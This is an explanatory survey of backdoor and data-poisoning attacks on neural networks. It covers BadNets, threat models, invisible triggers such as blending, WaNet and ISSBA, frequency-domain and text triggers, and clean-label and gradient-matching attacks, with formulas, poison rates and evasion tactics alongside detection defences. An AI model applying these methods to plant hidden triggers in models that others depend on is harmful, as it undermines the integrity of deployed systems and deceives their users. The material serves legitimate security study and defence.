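# Backdoor attacks on neural networks: hidden triggers, weaker attackers and triggers in the physical world

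## What a backdoor attack is and what a threat model specifies

In a backdoor attack, an attacker plants a hidden behaviour in a neural network while it is being built. The finished model works normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a trigger, the model produces the output the attacker wants. The trigger can be a pattern, an object, a phrase or a sound that the attacker chose in advance. Some researchers call this a trojan. Research on the subject grew quickly in 2017, when several groups demonstrated the attack within months of one another. Most of the literature still concerns images, but *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) already listed cases in text, audio, source code and game playing.

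The standard example of a backdoor attack is *BadNets*, by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) at New York University. They trained a recogniser for US traffic signs that was about as accurate as one without a backdoor, but usually labelled a stop sign as a speed-limit sign if it had a yellow square the size of a Post-it note on it. Nearly every later attack is a variation on BadNets, and researchers still use it as the baseline.

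### How a network gets its labels right

An image classifier is a function that takes an image, represented as a grid of numbers, and returns a probability for each class, such as stop sign, speed limit or warning. The class with the highest probability is the answer. The probabilities depend on the image and on the model's weights, which are often millions of numbers. The builder sets these weights by collecting training data, meaning images paired with their correct labels, and running an algorithm that adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The loss measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels, summed over all the training images. The builder then tests the model on images held back from training and counts the correct answers.

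An attacker can exploit both training and testing. The training algorithm treats every label as correct, so it will fit a wrong label as readily as a right one. The test on held-back images shows only how the model treats images like those. If none of them has a yellow square on it, the test doesn't show how the model responds to yellow squares.

### The attack, step by step

The attacker begins by choosing a trigger and a target class, the output that triggered inputs should get. Adding the trigger is itself a function, T, which turns a clean image x into a triggered image T(x). For a patch it has a simple form:

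T(x) = (1 − m) · x + m · p

Here p is the patch image and m is a mask equal to 1 where the patch goes and 0 everywhere else. The formula pastes the patch over a few pixels and leaves the rest unchanged. Other triggers, such as a faint overlay or a slight warp of the whole image, need other functions.

Next the attacker plants the trigger. In BadNets, the attacker copies randomly chosen training images, pastes the trigger onto the copies, gives them the label the attacker wants and adds them to the training set. This is called dirty-label poisoning because the copies have the wrong labels. For example, a picture of a stop sign with a yellow square is labeled "speed limit". Either the victim trains a model on the mixture, or the attacker trains it and hands it over. Finally, after the model is deployed, possibly months later, the attacker presents it with an input that has the trigger on it.

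Training on the mixture amounts to minimising a joint loss, which Guo, Tondi and Barni (2022), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, split into two sums:

joint loss = Σ loss(f(x), y) over clean examples + Σ loss(f(T(x)), t) over poisoned examples

In this expression, f is the model, y is the correct label and t is the target class. The clean loss trains the model to classify ordinary inputs correctly, and the attack loss trains it to predict t when the trigger is present. The victim's training code needs no change because it already adds up the loss over every example.

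*Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) gives a more general version, which uses the average error on each group instead of the sum and puts an explicit weight λ on the attack term. It also adds a term for how easily a person or a program could notice the poisoned images. BadNets is the special case where that added term has weight zero and λ is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. With 500 poisoned images and 49,500 clean ones, λ is about 0.01. The attack term still has an effect at this small weight because the two error terms hardly compete. Clean images have no trigger, so fitting them barely constrains what the model does when it sees one. Li and colleagues attribute the attack to the excess learning ability of deep networks, which have enough spare capacity to learn a second rule.

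Gu and colleagues explained the idea with two imagined networks, one that classifies signs and another that detects the trigger and overrides the first network's output. Their attacker could not add a second network because the user had fixed the architecture, so the attacker had to use ordinary training to fit both functions into one set of weights. In their backdoored digit classifier, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters devoted to the trigger. They found no such filters in the traffic-sign model, but some groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was present.

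### What the two metrics count

Take a concrete case. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing, split evenly among the classes. Suppose the attacker wants every triggered image to come out as "truck" and can alter 1% of the training set. That is 500 images from the other nine classes, each with a patch pasted on and its label changed to "truck". The poison rate is 500 out of 50,000, or 1%. (Had the attacker added 500 copies, as in BadNets, it would be 500 out of 50,500, or 0.99%.)

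The 500 poisoned images make up 1% of the training set, but they are all in the truck class, which has grown from 5,000 images to 5,500. Anyone looking through that class would find a frog or an aeroplane labelled "truck" about once in every eleven pictures.

After training there are two things to measure:

- **Clean accuracy** uses the 10,000 test images as they are. If the model gets 9,450 right, its clean accuracy is 94.5%.
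- **Attack success rate (ASR)** uses the 9,000 test images that are not trucks, with the patch pasted on each. If 8,910 come out as "truck", the ASR is 99%.

Guo and colleagues' definition leaves out the real trucks. This matters because a model without a backdoor that ignored the patch would otherwise still score close to 10%, just by recognising trucks. Other definitions are looser, such as the formula in Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, which uses the whole test set.

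A successful attack needs both high clean accuracy and a high attack success rate (ASR). The victim can measure clean accuracy with a few labelled images, but cannot compute the ASR without the trigger, which only the attacker has.

Real results on CIFAR-10 are about as good for the attacker as the invented ones. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues re-ran BadNets on a ResNet18, a common mid-sized image network, in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (October 2026). At a poison rate of 5%, the ASR was 100% and clean accuracy was 94.5%, against 94.7% for a model with no backdoor. At 0.3%, which is 150 images, the ASR was still 100% and clean accuracy was the same as for the model with no backdoor. The attack was less effective on Imagenette, a ten-class set of larger photographs, where the ASR at 0.3% was 86.7%.

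In the original experiments, Gu and colleagues started with handwritten digits, used one bright pixel in the corner as the trigger, and tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the attack failed on at most 0.09% of triggered digits. For traffic signs, they used an object detector, a model that draws a labelled box around each object in an image, and 8,612 photographs sorted into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. When the trigger was a yellow square, the backdoored detector classified 90.3% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a model without the backdoor.

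That average does not show that accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9% in the yellow-square model, and to 76.3% in another version whose trigger was a small picture of a bomb. A buyer who checked only the average would have accepted the yellow-square model, though checking each class separately might have raised questions, at least about the bomb version.

### The threat model

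An attack success rate (ASR) of 100% means little unless we know what the attacker was allowed to do. Security researchers describe this in a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change.

The taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (2025) describes attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. It classes backdoors as integrity violations, meaning that the attacker wants to make the system give wrong answers of the attacker's choosing, rather than crash it or extract private data. Knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows the training data, architecture and training settings, to black-box, where the attacker knows almost nothing about the system. Capabilities include control of the training data, labels, weights, source code and test inputs. NIST notes that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control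 of both training and test data. The attacker has to plant the trigger and later present it to the model.

The main threat model in BadNets is outsourced training. A user who lacks computing power sends a training set and an architecture to an outside trainer and gets back weights. The user does not fully trust the trainer, so they measure the model's accuracy on private held-out data and reject it if accuracy falls below a threshold. The trainer never sees the held-out data and may not change the architecture, but may do anything else, including adding training examples, changing the training settings or setting the weights by hand.

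Outsourcing is one of three points at which an attacker can get in, and Li and colleagues set out who controls what at each.

| Point of entry | What the attacker controls | What the user still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Data: the user trains on somebody else's dataset | The training examples | The dataset once it arrives, the training, the model and its inputs |
| Training process: an outside platform trains the user's model | The training examples and the training procedure, but not the architecture | The finished model and its inputs |
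| Finished model: the user adopts a model somebody else trained | Examples, training, architecture and weights | The inputs, and the weights too if the user has the files and not just remote access |

The top row describes a data-only attacker, and the other two describe training-control attackers. An attack that needs only poisoned data also works for someone who runs the training or supplies the model, so results for data-only attackers are the most worrying, if they hold up. Gao and colleagues use a finer division, with six openings for an attacker, including tampered software libraries, training shared among many participants, and changes to the weights in memory after deployment.

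These are all ordinary situations. Almost half of the practitioners surveyed for *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) fine-tuned models from third parties, meaning they trained the models further on their own data.

Gu and colleagues also tested this case by retraining the final layers of a backdoored US traffic-sign model on clean Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. The new model was 74.9% accurate on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% accurate on signs with the trigger. A model without the backdoor, retrained the same way, was 70.2% accurate on the triggered signs. The backdoor had therefore survived in a weakened form, causing mistakes without steering them to a chosen class. Before releasing the model, the attacker could strengthen the backdoor by amplifying the neurons that respond to the trigger. Amplifying them twentyfold lowered accuracy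 on triggered signs to 45.1%, but it also lowered accuracy on clean signs to 68.3%, which a user might notice.

Because threat models differ this much, success rates from different papers often cannot be compared. Tajalli and colleagues measured ten attacks under one protocol but still declined to rank them, because some attackers had far more access than others.

### Two attacks that look similar

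Backdoors are easy to confuse with adversarial examples because both use an altered input to make a model give a wrong answer. An adversarial example, in which the alteration is often imperceptible, exploits a weakness that an honestly trained model already has, and Gu and colleagues compare such inputs to bugs. The attacker has to search for the alteration, using either the model's weights or many queries to it, and usually has to search again for each new image. With a backdoor, the attacker creates the weakness during training, so the trigger can be almost anything, works on image after image, and takes no computation to apply.

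Universal adversarial patches resemble backdoor triggers because a single pattern can fool a clean model on many different images. Gao and colleagues call these patches a kind of "ghost" backdoor. But a patch's appearance depends on the model, so an attacker cannot decide that it will be a yellow square, and it usually succeeds less often than a planted trigger. Protection against one kind of attack also does not carry over to the other. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which training a model to resist adversarial examples made it more vulnerable to backdoors.

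Backdoor attacks also differ from poisoning that makes a model worse overall. An attacker who floods a spam filter's training data with misleading messages wants to make the filter useless, and the damage shows up in routine accuracy checks, as NIST notes. Gu and colleagues discuss an earlier attack on jointly trained models that poisoned 10% of the data and caused one class to be misclassified 99% of the time. They doubted that anyone would deploy the resulting model, because a validation set would immediately expose the problem, whereas a backdoored model passes that check. Targeted poisoning, another related attack, makes a model misclassify a few inputs that the attacker chose in advance. It uses no trigger, so the attacker cannot extend the effect to a new input by putting a sticker on it.

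### What BadNets took for granted

BadNets was a convincing demonstration, but it assumed conditions that made the attack easy. Much of the later research removes those conditions.

The poisoned examples in BadNets were conspicuous. A person who looked at a stop sign labelled "speed limit" with a visible patch on it would see both the patch and the wrong label. Software defences also work well against the attack. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested 16 defences in *BackdoorBench*, and most of them removed BadNets easily. Later attackers hid the trigger, kept the labels correct, or did both.

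The attacker also controlled the whole training process and had access to the full dataset. In some of the digit experiments, Gu and colleagues had to change the training settings to get the poisoned model to train properly. An attacker who can only add images to someone else's dataset could not make those changes. Later researchers studied how much of this access the attack needs.

Finally, the triggers were almost all digital. The researchers pasted the yellow square into image files and scaled it to the size of each sign, but could not tilt it to match the sign's angle. An attacker on a real road cannot edit the image file, so the trigger has to be an object in the scene, and the model has to recognise it despite the effects of distance, lighting and the camera. Gu and colleagues tried this once, by sticking a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographing it. The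 model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This shows that a physical trigger can work, but measuring how often it works would take many more photographs.

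## Triggers people cannot see

Attackers have made triggers harder to notice than the yellow square in BadNets by spreading them thinly over the whole image, disguising them as something that belongs there, or moving existing pixels instead of adding new ones. A network can learn a trigger that people miss because training rewards it for using any regularity that predicts the label, even one that changes each pixel only slightly. But *Imperceptible Backdoor Attack* (2022) notes that a model hardly learns a trigger that is too faint, so each of these methods gives up some attack success to make the trigger less visible.

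### Faint patterns

The simplest method is to fade a second picture into the first. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, used this formula:

x′ = (1 − a) · x + a · t

Here x is the clean image, t is a pattern of the same size and a is the blend ratio, between 0 and 1. Pixel values run from 0 to 255. If a pixel has the value 200 and the pattern has 50 at the same place, a = 0.2 gives a new value of 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 50 = 170, which is visibly darker. With a = 0.02, the new value is 197. At that ratio, no pattern can change a pixel by more than about 5 levels.

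Chen and colleagues attacked a face-recognition model with two patterns, a Hello Kitty cartoon and a square of random coloured noise. They also noticed that the two blend ratios, one for training and one for use, need not match. The attacker can keep the pattern faint in the training images, where somebody might look, and make it stronger later. With the cartoon at a ratio of 0.02 in a small number of poisoned images, the ASR was 37% when the test images had a ratio of 0.1, and 83% when they had 0.2. The noise needed more: a ratio of 0.2 in training and 0.5 in the test images gave 97%. But at 0.2 the noise was still hard to see, while the cartoon showed up like a watermark. (The researchers judged this by looking at examples.)

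Blending the trigger more strongly into the training images can make the attack less effective when the trigger is faint at test time. When Chen and colleagues used ten times as many poisoned images, noise blended in at a test ratio of 0.1 worked 45% of the time on a model trained at the same ratio, but only 14% of the time on one trained at 0.2. The second model had probably learned to rely on a stronger signal.

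Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, added a wave instead of a picture. Researchers now call this attack SIG. The value added to the pixel in row i and column j is

v(i, j) = Δ · sin(2π · j · f / m)

where m is the number of columns, f is the number of waves across the image and Δ is the strength. Because the row doesn't appear on the right-hand side, the result is a set of vertical stripes. For German traffic signs 32 pixels wide, Barni and colleagues used six waves and a strength of 20, so the stripes repeat about every five pixels and change no pixel by more than 20 levels. They described this as almost, but not perfectly, invisible.

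For handwritten digits, Barni and colleagues had used a simpler trigger, a ramp that slowly brightens the image from left to right. The network detected the ramp easily on a plain dark background, but it was hard to detect in busy photographs of traffic signs. A background that hides a trigger from people can thus hide it from the network too. Making the ramp stronger at test time greatly increased the attack success rate. With "7" as the target class and a ramp of strength 30 on 30% of the training sevens, the rate was 49% at the same strength and 87% at strength 80. The published averages for traffic signs overstate the attack's success because they cover only the seven classes that were easiest to attack.

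### Reflections and warps

A trigger can also be visible but look as if it belongs in the photograph. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Reflection Backdoor*, imitated the reflections that appear when someone takes a photograph through glass. Their attack, Refool, adds a second photograph r after passing it through a filter k:

x′ = x + r ⊗ k

The symbol ⊗ stands for convolution, which replaces each pixel with a weighted mix of its neighbours. The filter k depends on the kind of reflection. If the reflected object is in focus, k is a number that dims it, and if it is out of focus, k blurs it. Thick glass reflects the object twice, so k makes two copies, one slightly shifted.

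Liu and colleagues selected the 200 most effective reflections from 5,000 ordinary photographs by repeatedly training a model and scoring each reflection on how often it produced the target class. They used German traffic signs for this selection, but the same 200 reflections also worked on other signs, faces and everyday objects. The attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 75% to 92%, with at most 3.3% of the training images poisoned and all the labels left correct. The variety of reflections made the trigger hard to remove. When the researchers tested defenses that assumed knowledge of the trigger, subtracting SIG's wave cut its ASR from 73% to 17%, while a reflection-removal program cut Refool's only from 92% to 85%.

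In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) bent the image slightly instead of adding anything to it, reasoning that people are much worse at spotting small distortions than things that don't belong. The attacker lays a coarse grid of control points over the image (4 × 4 in the main experiments), gives each point a small random shift, and interpolates between the points to get a shift for every pixel. Each pixel in the new image then takes its value from the shifted position in the old one. If that position lies a quarter of the way from a pixel with value 200 to one with value 160, the new value is 190. The attacker draws the random shifts once and applies the same warp to every image.

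At first, the models reached a high ASR by detecting pixel-level traces of the interpolation rather than the warp itself, which made the backdoor easier to find. Nguyen and Tran added a further 20% of training images with other random warps and correct labels, so that the model had to learn one particular warp. They assumed that the attacker controls training. On CIFAR-10, with 10% of the images poisoned, the ASR was 99.6% and clean accuracy was 94.2%.

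WaNet has worked less well on larger photographs. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) re-ran it with a poison rate of 5% in *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers*. On pictures of dogs, its ASR was 99.6%, but clean accuracy was only 66.5%, low enough for a buyer to notice. Most of the other attacks left clean accuracy above 85%. On pictures of food, WaNet's ASR was 34.9% with one network and 94.0% with another.

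### A different change in every image

Blending, SIG and WaNet each apply the same pattern or warp to every poisoned image, so a defender who finds it in one has found it in all of them. Attackers can avoid this repetition with steganography, the practice of hiding messages inside pictures.

The simplest form of image steganography hides data in the last binary digit of each pixel value. A computer stores 200 as 11001000, and changing the final digit gives 201. In *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019), the attacker writes the trigger into these last digits. The model learned larger triggers more easily, but the attacker had to balance the attack's success against the trigger's invisibility.

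Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, replaced the fixed rule with a pair of neural networks. An encoder takes an image and a short string, such as the name of the target class, and returns an image that looks the same. A decoder is trained to recover the string from that image. The attacker trains the two together, penalising the encoder for visible changes and both networks for errors in the recovered string. The encoder learns to hide the same string as different noise in each image, depending on its content. The attacker then runs the encoder on some training images, relabels them as the target class and hands over the data. The victim trains a model on this data without the decoder, and the model learns to associate the encoder's noise with the target class.

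An attacker can carry out this attack, known as ISSBA, by changing only the training data. In Wang and colleagues' tests, its attack success rate was 99.4% on images of dogs and 96.1% on images of food, without WaNet's loss of accuracy on clean images.

### Can people spot them?

Nguyen and Tran tested whether people could spot triggered images. They picked 25 images of traffic signs at random, made a triggered copy of each, and mixed the copies with the originals. They told 40 people how each attack worked and what to look for, then asked them to judge whether each of the 50 images was genuine, which gave 2,000 answers per attack.

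Wang and colleagues ran a similar test in which 40 people each judged 20 images per attack, giving 800 answers for each attack. The table gives the errors in both tests. The first figure in each cell is the share of triggered images that people took for genuine, and the second is the share of clean images that they wrongly flagged. Random guessing would give about 50% for both.

| Trigger | Nguyen and Tran | Wang and colleagues |
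|---|---|---|
| Patch | 8.7% / 6.1% | not tested |
| Blended | 1.4% / 10.1% | 2.0% / 1.8% |
| SIG | 2.7% / 2.6% | 1.0% / 1.3% |
| Refool | 2.3% / 13.1% | not tested |
| ISSBA | not tested | 33.8% / 34.8% |
| WaNet | 38.6% / 17.4% | 42.3% / 28.5% |

Blending and SIG, which the literature routinely classifies as invisible attacks, fooled almost nobody on the panel. In the first test they did worse than the plain patch. A fainter blend would have fooled more of the panel but somewhat lowered the attack success rate, and researchers use settings like the ones tested here when they report high success rates.

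The triggers in WaNet and ISSBA are much harder to see. The panel still caught 61% of the WaNet images, so Nguyen and Tran overstate their result when they conclude that humans cannot detect them. Some people noticed that a round sign was not quite round, or that a straight edge curved slightly.

But the panel had a much easier job than a real inspector would. They knew that an attack was under way and what kind it was, and half of the images they saw contained triggers. If a guard with the same error rates checked 1,000 signs, ten of which carried WaNet's trigger, the guard would catch about six of the ten. The guard would also flag about 172 clean signs, and few organisations would keep up a check with that many false alarms for long.

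### What the similarity scores miss

Panels are slow and expensive, so most researchers compute a score that compares the triggered image with the clean one. There are three common ones. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, is based on the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared change in pixel value:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images in small windows and gives 1 if they are identical. LPIPS passes both images through a trained network and measures the distance between their latent representations, so a lower score means the images are more similar.

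The PSNR for SIG can be calculated by hand. The average of a squared sine wave is half the square of its peak, so a strength of 20 gives an MSE of 200 and a PSNR of 25.1. Chen (2024), in *An Invisible Backdoor Attack Based On Semantic Feature*, measured exactly these values on CIFAR-10, along with a PSNR of 25.4 for a BadNets patch. By this score, a small, glaring patch and faint stripes across the whole image are about equally visible, because changing a few pixels a lot can produce the same average error as changing all of them a little.

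SSIM is no better at predicting which triggers people miss. On traffic signs, Chen reported SSIM scores of 0.999 for the patch and 0.960 for WaNet, which would make the patch stealthier. LPIPS gave the same ranking on that dataset, but not on CIFAR-10. But in Nguyen and Tran's test, also on traffic signs, people missed WaNet more than four times as often as the patch.

All three scores also need the clean original, which an inspector doesn't have. Wang and colleagues pointed this out and built an attack that exploits it. They used an image generator to add an ordinary object to each picture, such as a harness on a dog. This changes many pixels and would score badly, but people trying to tell these pictures from photographs of dogs that really wore a harness were wrong 51% of the time.

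High scores can also result partly from how an attack is trained. Chen's attack trains a generator to make triggered images, and one of the two terms the generator minimises is the squared pixel difference, which PSNR measures. The attack's PSNR on CIFAR-10 was 34.8, against 29.6 for WaNet. The changes are no doubt small, but PSNR doesn't measure whether a person would notice them.

### Compression, resizing and noise

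Faint triggers are fragile because ordinary image processing discards small differences. JPEG compression, for instance, splits an image into waves of different frequencies and rounds the strength of each to a multiple of some step. If the step is 20 and the trigger raises one of these strengths from 41 to 47, both numbers round to 40 and that part of the trigger is lost. A message in the last binary digit of each pixel is even less likely to survive.

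Resizing weakens a trigger by averaging neighbouring pixels. A trigger that brightens one pixel and darkens the next cancels out completely when the image shrinks to half its width. Patterns that change more gradually survive better: averaging pairs of columns leaves SIG's stripes, as used on the traffic signs, with 83% of their strength, and averaging groups of four leaves 32%. If the victim resizes or compresses the data before training, the trigger may be gone before the model trains on it.

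Wang and colleagues tested how much distortion the triggers survive after training by blurring, compressing or adding noise to the triggered test images. They found that compression and noise could disable almost all of the invisible triggers. Printing and photographing an image can do similar damage. But Wang and colleagues used very heavy compression, with JPEG quality settings from 1 to 30 out of 100, and most photographs online have much higher settings, so the experiment doesn't show that uploading a picture to a website makes it safe. It does show that faint triggers break sooner than conspicuous ones.

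Data augmentation offers limited protection against these triggers. Builders routinely crop, rotate and flip training images at random so that the model can handle varied inputs, and this could in principle scramble a trigger. Nguyen and Tran trained with random crops and rotations, plus flips on CIFAR-10, and still got an ASR close to 100%. Liu and colleagues also used crops and rotations on their images of signs and faces. A trigger that covers the whole image mostly survives a small crop, and training on it in many positions may even make the backdoor sturdier. However, Nguyen and Tran report that laying a second picture over the first breaks WaNet's warp.

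### Traces in the frequencies

An image that looks clean can still have an unusual frequency spectrum. The discrete cosine transform represents an image as a sum of waves, from slow changes in brightness to rapid changes between neighbouring pixels, and gives the strength of each. In natural photographs the slow waves hold most of the energy, but sharp edges and fine noise need fast waves. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (2021) compared the average spectrum of clean images with that of images carrying various triggers, and found that the triggers left traces in the spectrum that were hard to see in the images themselves.

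A defender can use this to build a detector without knowing the trigger. The defender damages some clean images with random white blocks, noise or shadows, then trains a classifier to tell the damaged images from the clean ones by their spectra. The classifier can be small. *Twin Trigger Generative Networks for Backdoor Attacks against Object Detection* (2024) used AlexNet, a simple network by current standards.

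That work, however, used the classifier to develop an attack. The attackers trained a second network to produce triggers, rewarded it when the classifier labeled its images clean, and added a smoothing layer that filters out high frequencies. The resulting low-frequency trigger is faint in the image and also blends into the spectrum.

*Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* (2024) reaches a similar result by working on the spectrum directly. The attacker transforms the image, adds small amounts to a few chosen frequencies and transforms it back. The amounts are small because larger ones, though they would also work, stand out in the spectrum as a patch does in the image. The attacker can't test triggers on the victim's model, so they train a surrogate and run an evolutionary search on it to choose which frequencies to change and by how much. The search keeps and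 varies the triggers that work best.

In *The Eminence in Shadow* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026), the attacker again uses a surrogate model, but adjusts the trigger until the latent representations of triggered images move close to the centre of the target class. A cap on the change to any single pixel keeps the trigger faint. Feng and colleagues report an attack success rate of at least 90% with very few poisoned images, which also leaves fewer for an inspector to find. However, their comparison of ten attacks shows how loosely the field uses the word "invisible", since it applies the label to blending even though people caught at least 98% of blended images in both panel tests.

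### Triggers in text

Text has no pixels to change slightly, so attackers have to hide triggers in it differently. A crude trigger is an odd word inserted into a sentence, which a reader will notice and a program can find by checking whether the sentence reads more naturally without it. A subtler attack rewrites the poisoned sentences in one unusual grammatical form while keeping their meaning. For example, "The film bored me" might become "When I saw the film, it bored me", with every poisoned review starting with the same kind of clause. The trigger is the sentence structure, so no single word looks out of place. A writing style, such as the English of the King James Bible, can also be the trigger.

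These triggers also have weaknesses. A writer may use the same construction by chance and set off the backdoor, which never happens with a random string of letters. Paraphrasing the input can also remove the trigger.

### Who is looking?

All this effort pays off only if a person examines the images, and who that person might be depends on the threat model.

When the attacker controls training, no outsider sees the poisoned data. WaNet is an attack of this kind. The customer receives a finished model, so only the images the attacker presents later could reveal the attack. A hidden trigger is valuable if a person, such as a moderator or border guard, also sees those images, but a visible one, such as a cartoon cat across the picture, would work just as well if the input goes straight from a camera or upload form to the model.

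A developer who receives such a model can search it for a trigger instead of inspecting images. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) starts with a random trigger of some general type, such as a patch, a blend or a warp, applies it to a few clean images, and keeps altering it to push more of them into a target class. If it finds a trigger that works nearly every time, the model has a backdoor. Popovic and colleagues report almost perfect detection on the attacks they tried. Making a trigger faint does not hide it from this search, which measures only the trigger's effect on the output.

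An attacker who can only poison data is the most exposed to human inspection, because the poisoned images sit in the victim's own dataset. Even so, people often check that data only lightly. In Feng and colleagues' threat model, the victim gathers data from web scraping, uploads and crowdsourcing, and relies on automated filters to clean it.

Barni and colleagues pointed out that a wrong label exposes a poisoned image whether or not the trigger is visible. For ISSBA, for example, Li and colleagues trained on 200 classes of 500 images each and poisoned 10% of the total, or 10,000 images, relabelling them all as a single class. That class then held roughly twenty wrongly labelled images for every correct one, so a person checking the labels would not have needed to see the trigger to notice the poisoning.

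## Poisoned examples with correct labels

Even when the trigger is perfectly hidden, the poisoned images have wrong labels, such as "speed limit" on a stop sign, and mislabelled images aren't hard to find in a large dataset. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) trained an ordinary classifier on 1,024 trusted images and ran it on a training set of 50,000 that contained 100 poisoned ones. They then looked at the 300 images whose labels the classifier rated least likely. About 20 of these were poisoned, whereas a random 300 would contain fewer than one poisoned image on average.

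Clean-label poisoning avoids this problem. The attacker alters only images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels alone. If the target class is "truck", the attacker alters only images of trucks. The attack is difficult because the trigger must later make the model classify frogs as trucks, even though no training image of a frog contains the trigger.

### Why pasting on a trigger is not enough

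Pasting the BadNets patch onto correctly labelled trucks usually fails to create a backdoor. The wheels and cab are enough to predict "truck", so the loss on the image is already low and learning the patch would barely reduce it. When a patched frog is labelled "truck", only the patch predicts the label, so the model has to learn it.

Turner and colleagues tried adding the patch to correctly labelled images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Even when they patched a quarter of the target class, or 1,250 images, the attack success rate (ASR) exceeded 50% for only one class. With wrong labels, about 75 images were enough. In *Narcissus*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) used 25 poisoned images and found that the patch had an ASR of 88.1% with wrong labels and 2.6% with correct ones.

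An attacker can force the model to learn the patch by poisoning most of the class, but this makes the model less accurate on clean images of that class. When Zeng and colleagues poisoned 70% of the target class, the ASR passed 90%, but clean accuracy on the class fell from 94% to about 85%. A victim who checks each class separately would notice the drop. When Turner and colleagues put the patch on every image in the class, the model relied on the patch so heavily that it misclassified the whole class without it.

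### Making the image harder to classify

Turner and colleagues' solution was to weaken the evidence that competes with the trigger. The attacker takes a model trained separately and makes small changes to a truck image that raise the model's loss on the correct label:

x_adv = the x′ within distance ε of x that maximises loss(f(x′), truck)

The attacker alters a training image of a truck as if making an adversarial example, then pastes on the trigger and keeps the label "truck". The picture still looks like a truck to a person, but to the model its features now resemble those of another class, so the model can fit the label most easily by relying on the trigger. Turner and colleagues limited the alteration to ε = 300, measured as straight-line distance over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image. Spread evenly, that is a change of about 5 levels out of 255 in each number.

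With 75 altered images, 0.15% of the training set, the ASR exceeded 50% for half of the classes. When Turner and colleagues removed the trigger from the poisoned images, the model's loss on them stayed high throughout training, so the model was relying on the trigger, as they had proposed.

They also tried blending each image towards another class with an image generator, which worked less well. They attributed this to the blended images being blurry. A model can learn a weak link between trigger and label when nothing else in the picture is clear, but at test time the clear features of a sharp picture, such as one of a frog, outweigh that link. Adding random noise gave some support for this explanation, since a little noise usually helped the attack and a lot hurt it.

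These first results used a conspicuous patch in one corner and no data augmentation. Random crops and flips made that patch almost useless. Turner and colleagues restored the attack by repeating the patch in all four corners, and made the patch less visible by fading it to 16 levels. The attack then needed about 300 images. Using the faint patch in training and a full-strength one at test time raised the ASR to nearly 100% wherever the ASR with the faint patch had exceeded 20%.

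The attacker in the main experiments knew the victim's architecture and training procedure and had similar data. An attacker with a different architecture and a related dataset was less successful but still did much better than one who only pasted on the patch.

### Keeping the trigger out of the training data

In Turner and colleagues' attack, the trigger is still there for an inspector to find. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, removed it from the training data altogether. Suppose the attacker wants coffeepots with a patch on them to come out as Scottish deerhounds. The attacker starts with a photograph t of a deerhound and a photograph s̃ of a coffeepot with the patch, and searches for an image z that solves

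minimise ‖f(z) − f(s̃)‖², with no pixel value of z more than 16 levels from t

Here f gives the latent representation of an image. The resulting image z looks like a deerhound, but the network represents it much like a coffeepot with the patch. The victim trains a classifier on these representations, and the classifier has to put z on the deerhound side of its boundary. Real coffeepots with the patch have representations close to that of z, so many of them end up on that side too. To make the attack work on new photographs, Saha and colleagues made many such images together, matching them at each step to different coffeepots with the patch in different places.

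They tested the attack on ten pairs of classes from ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs. For each pair they added 100 poisoned images to 800 clean ones of the target class and trained a two-way classifier. It was 98.2% accurate on clean images but only 43.7% accurate on source images with the patch, an ASR of 56.3%. On pairs from CIFAR-10, with 800 poisoned images, the ASR was 81.8%.

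The attack depends on the attacker knowing f. In the main experiments, the victim downloaded a known network, AlexNet, and retrained only its last layer, so the representations the attacker had relied on did not change. In a variant that used representations from an earlier layer, retraining three layers instead of one lowered the ASR from about 50% to 35%. The attack was also weaker with more classes. With 400 poisoned images, its ASR was 69% on one chosen source class among 20, but 31% when the attacker tried to redirect every class.

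### Matching gradients

Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, wanted a hidden trigger that would survive training from scratch, when the victim starts with random weights and no fixed representation exists to aim at. They aimed at the training updates instead. A gradient is a list showing how the loss would change with each weight, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. The attacker would like the weights to move as if the dataset contained source images with the patch and the wrong label. Souri and colleagues therefore altered correctly labelled images until they produced nearly the same movement, by minimising

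A = 1 − (g_train · g_adv) / (‖g_train‖ ‖g_adv‖)

Here, g_train is the average gradient from the altered images with their correct labels, and g_adv is the average gradient from patched source images labelled as the target class. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between them. A is 0 if both would move the weights in the same direction, 1 if the directions are at right angles, and 2 if they are opposite.

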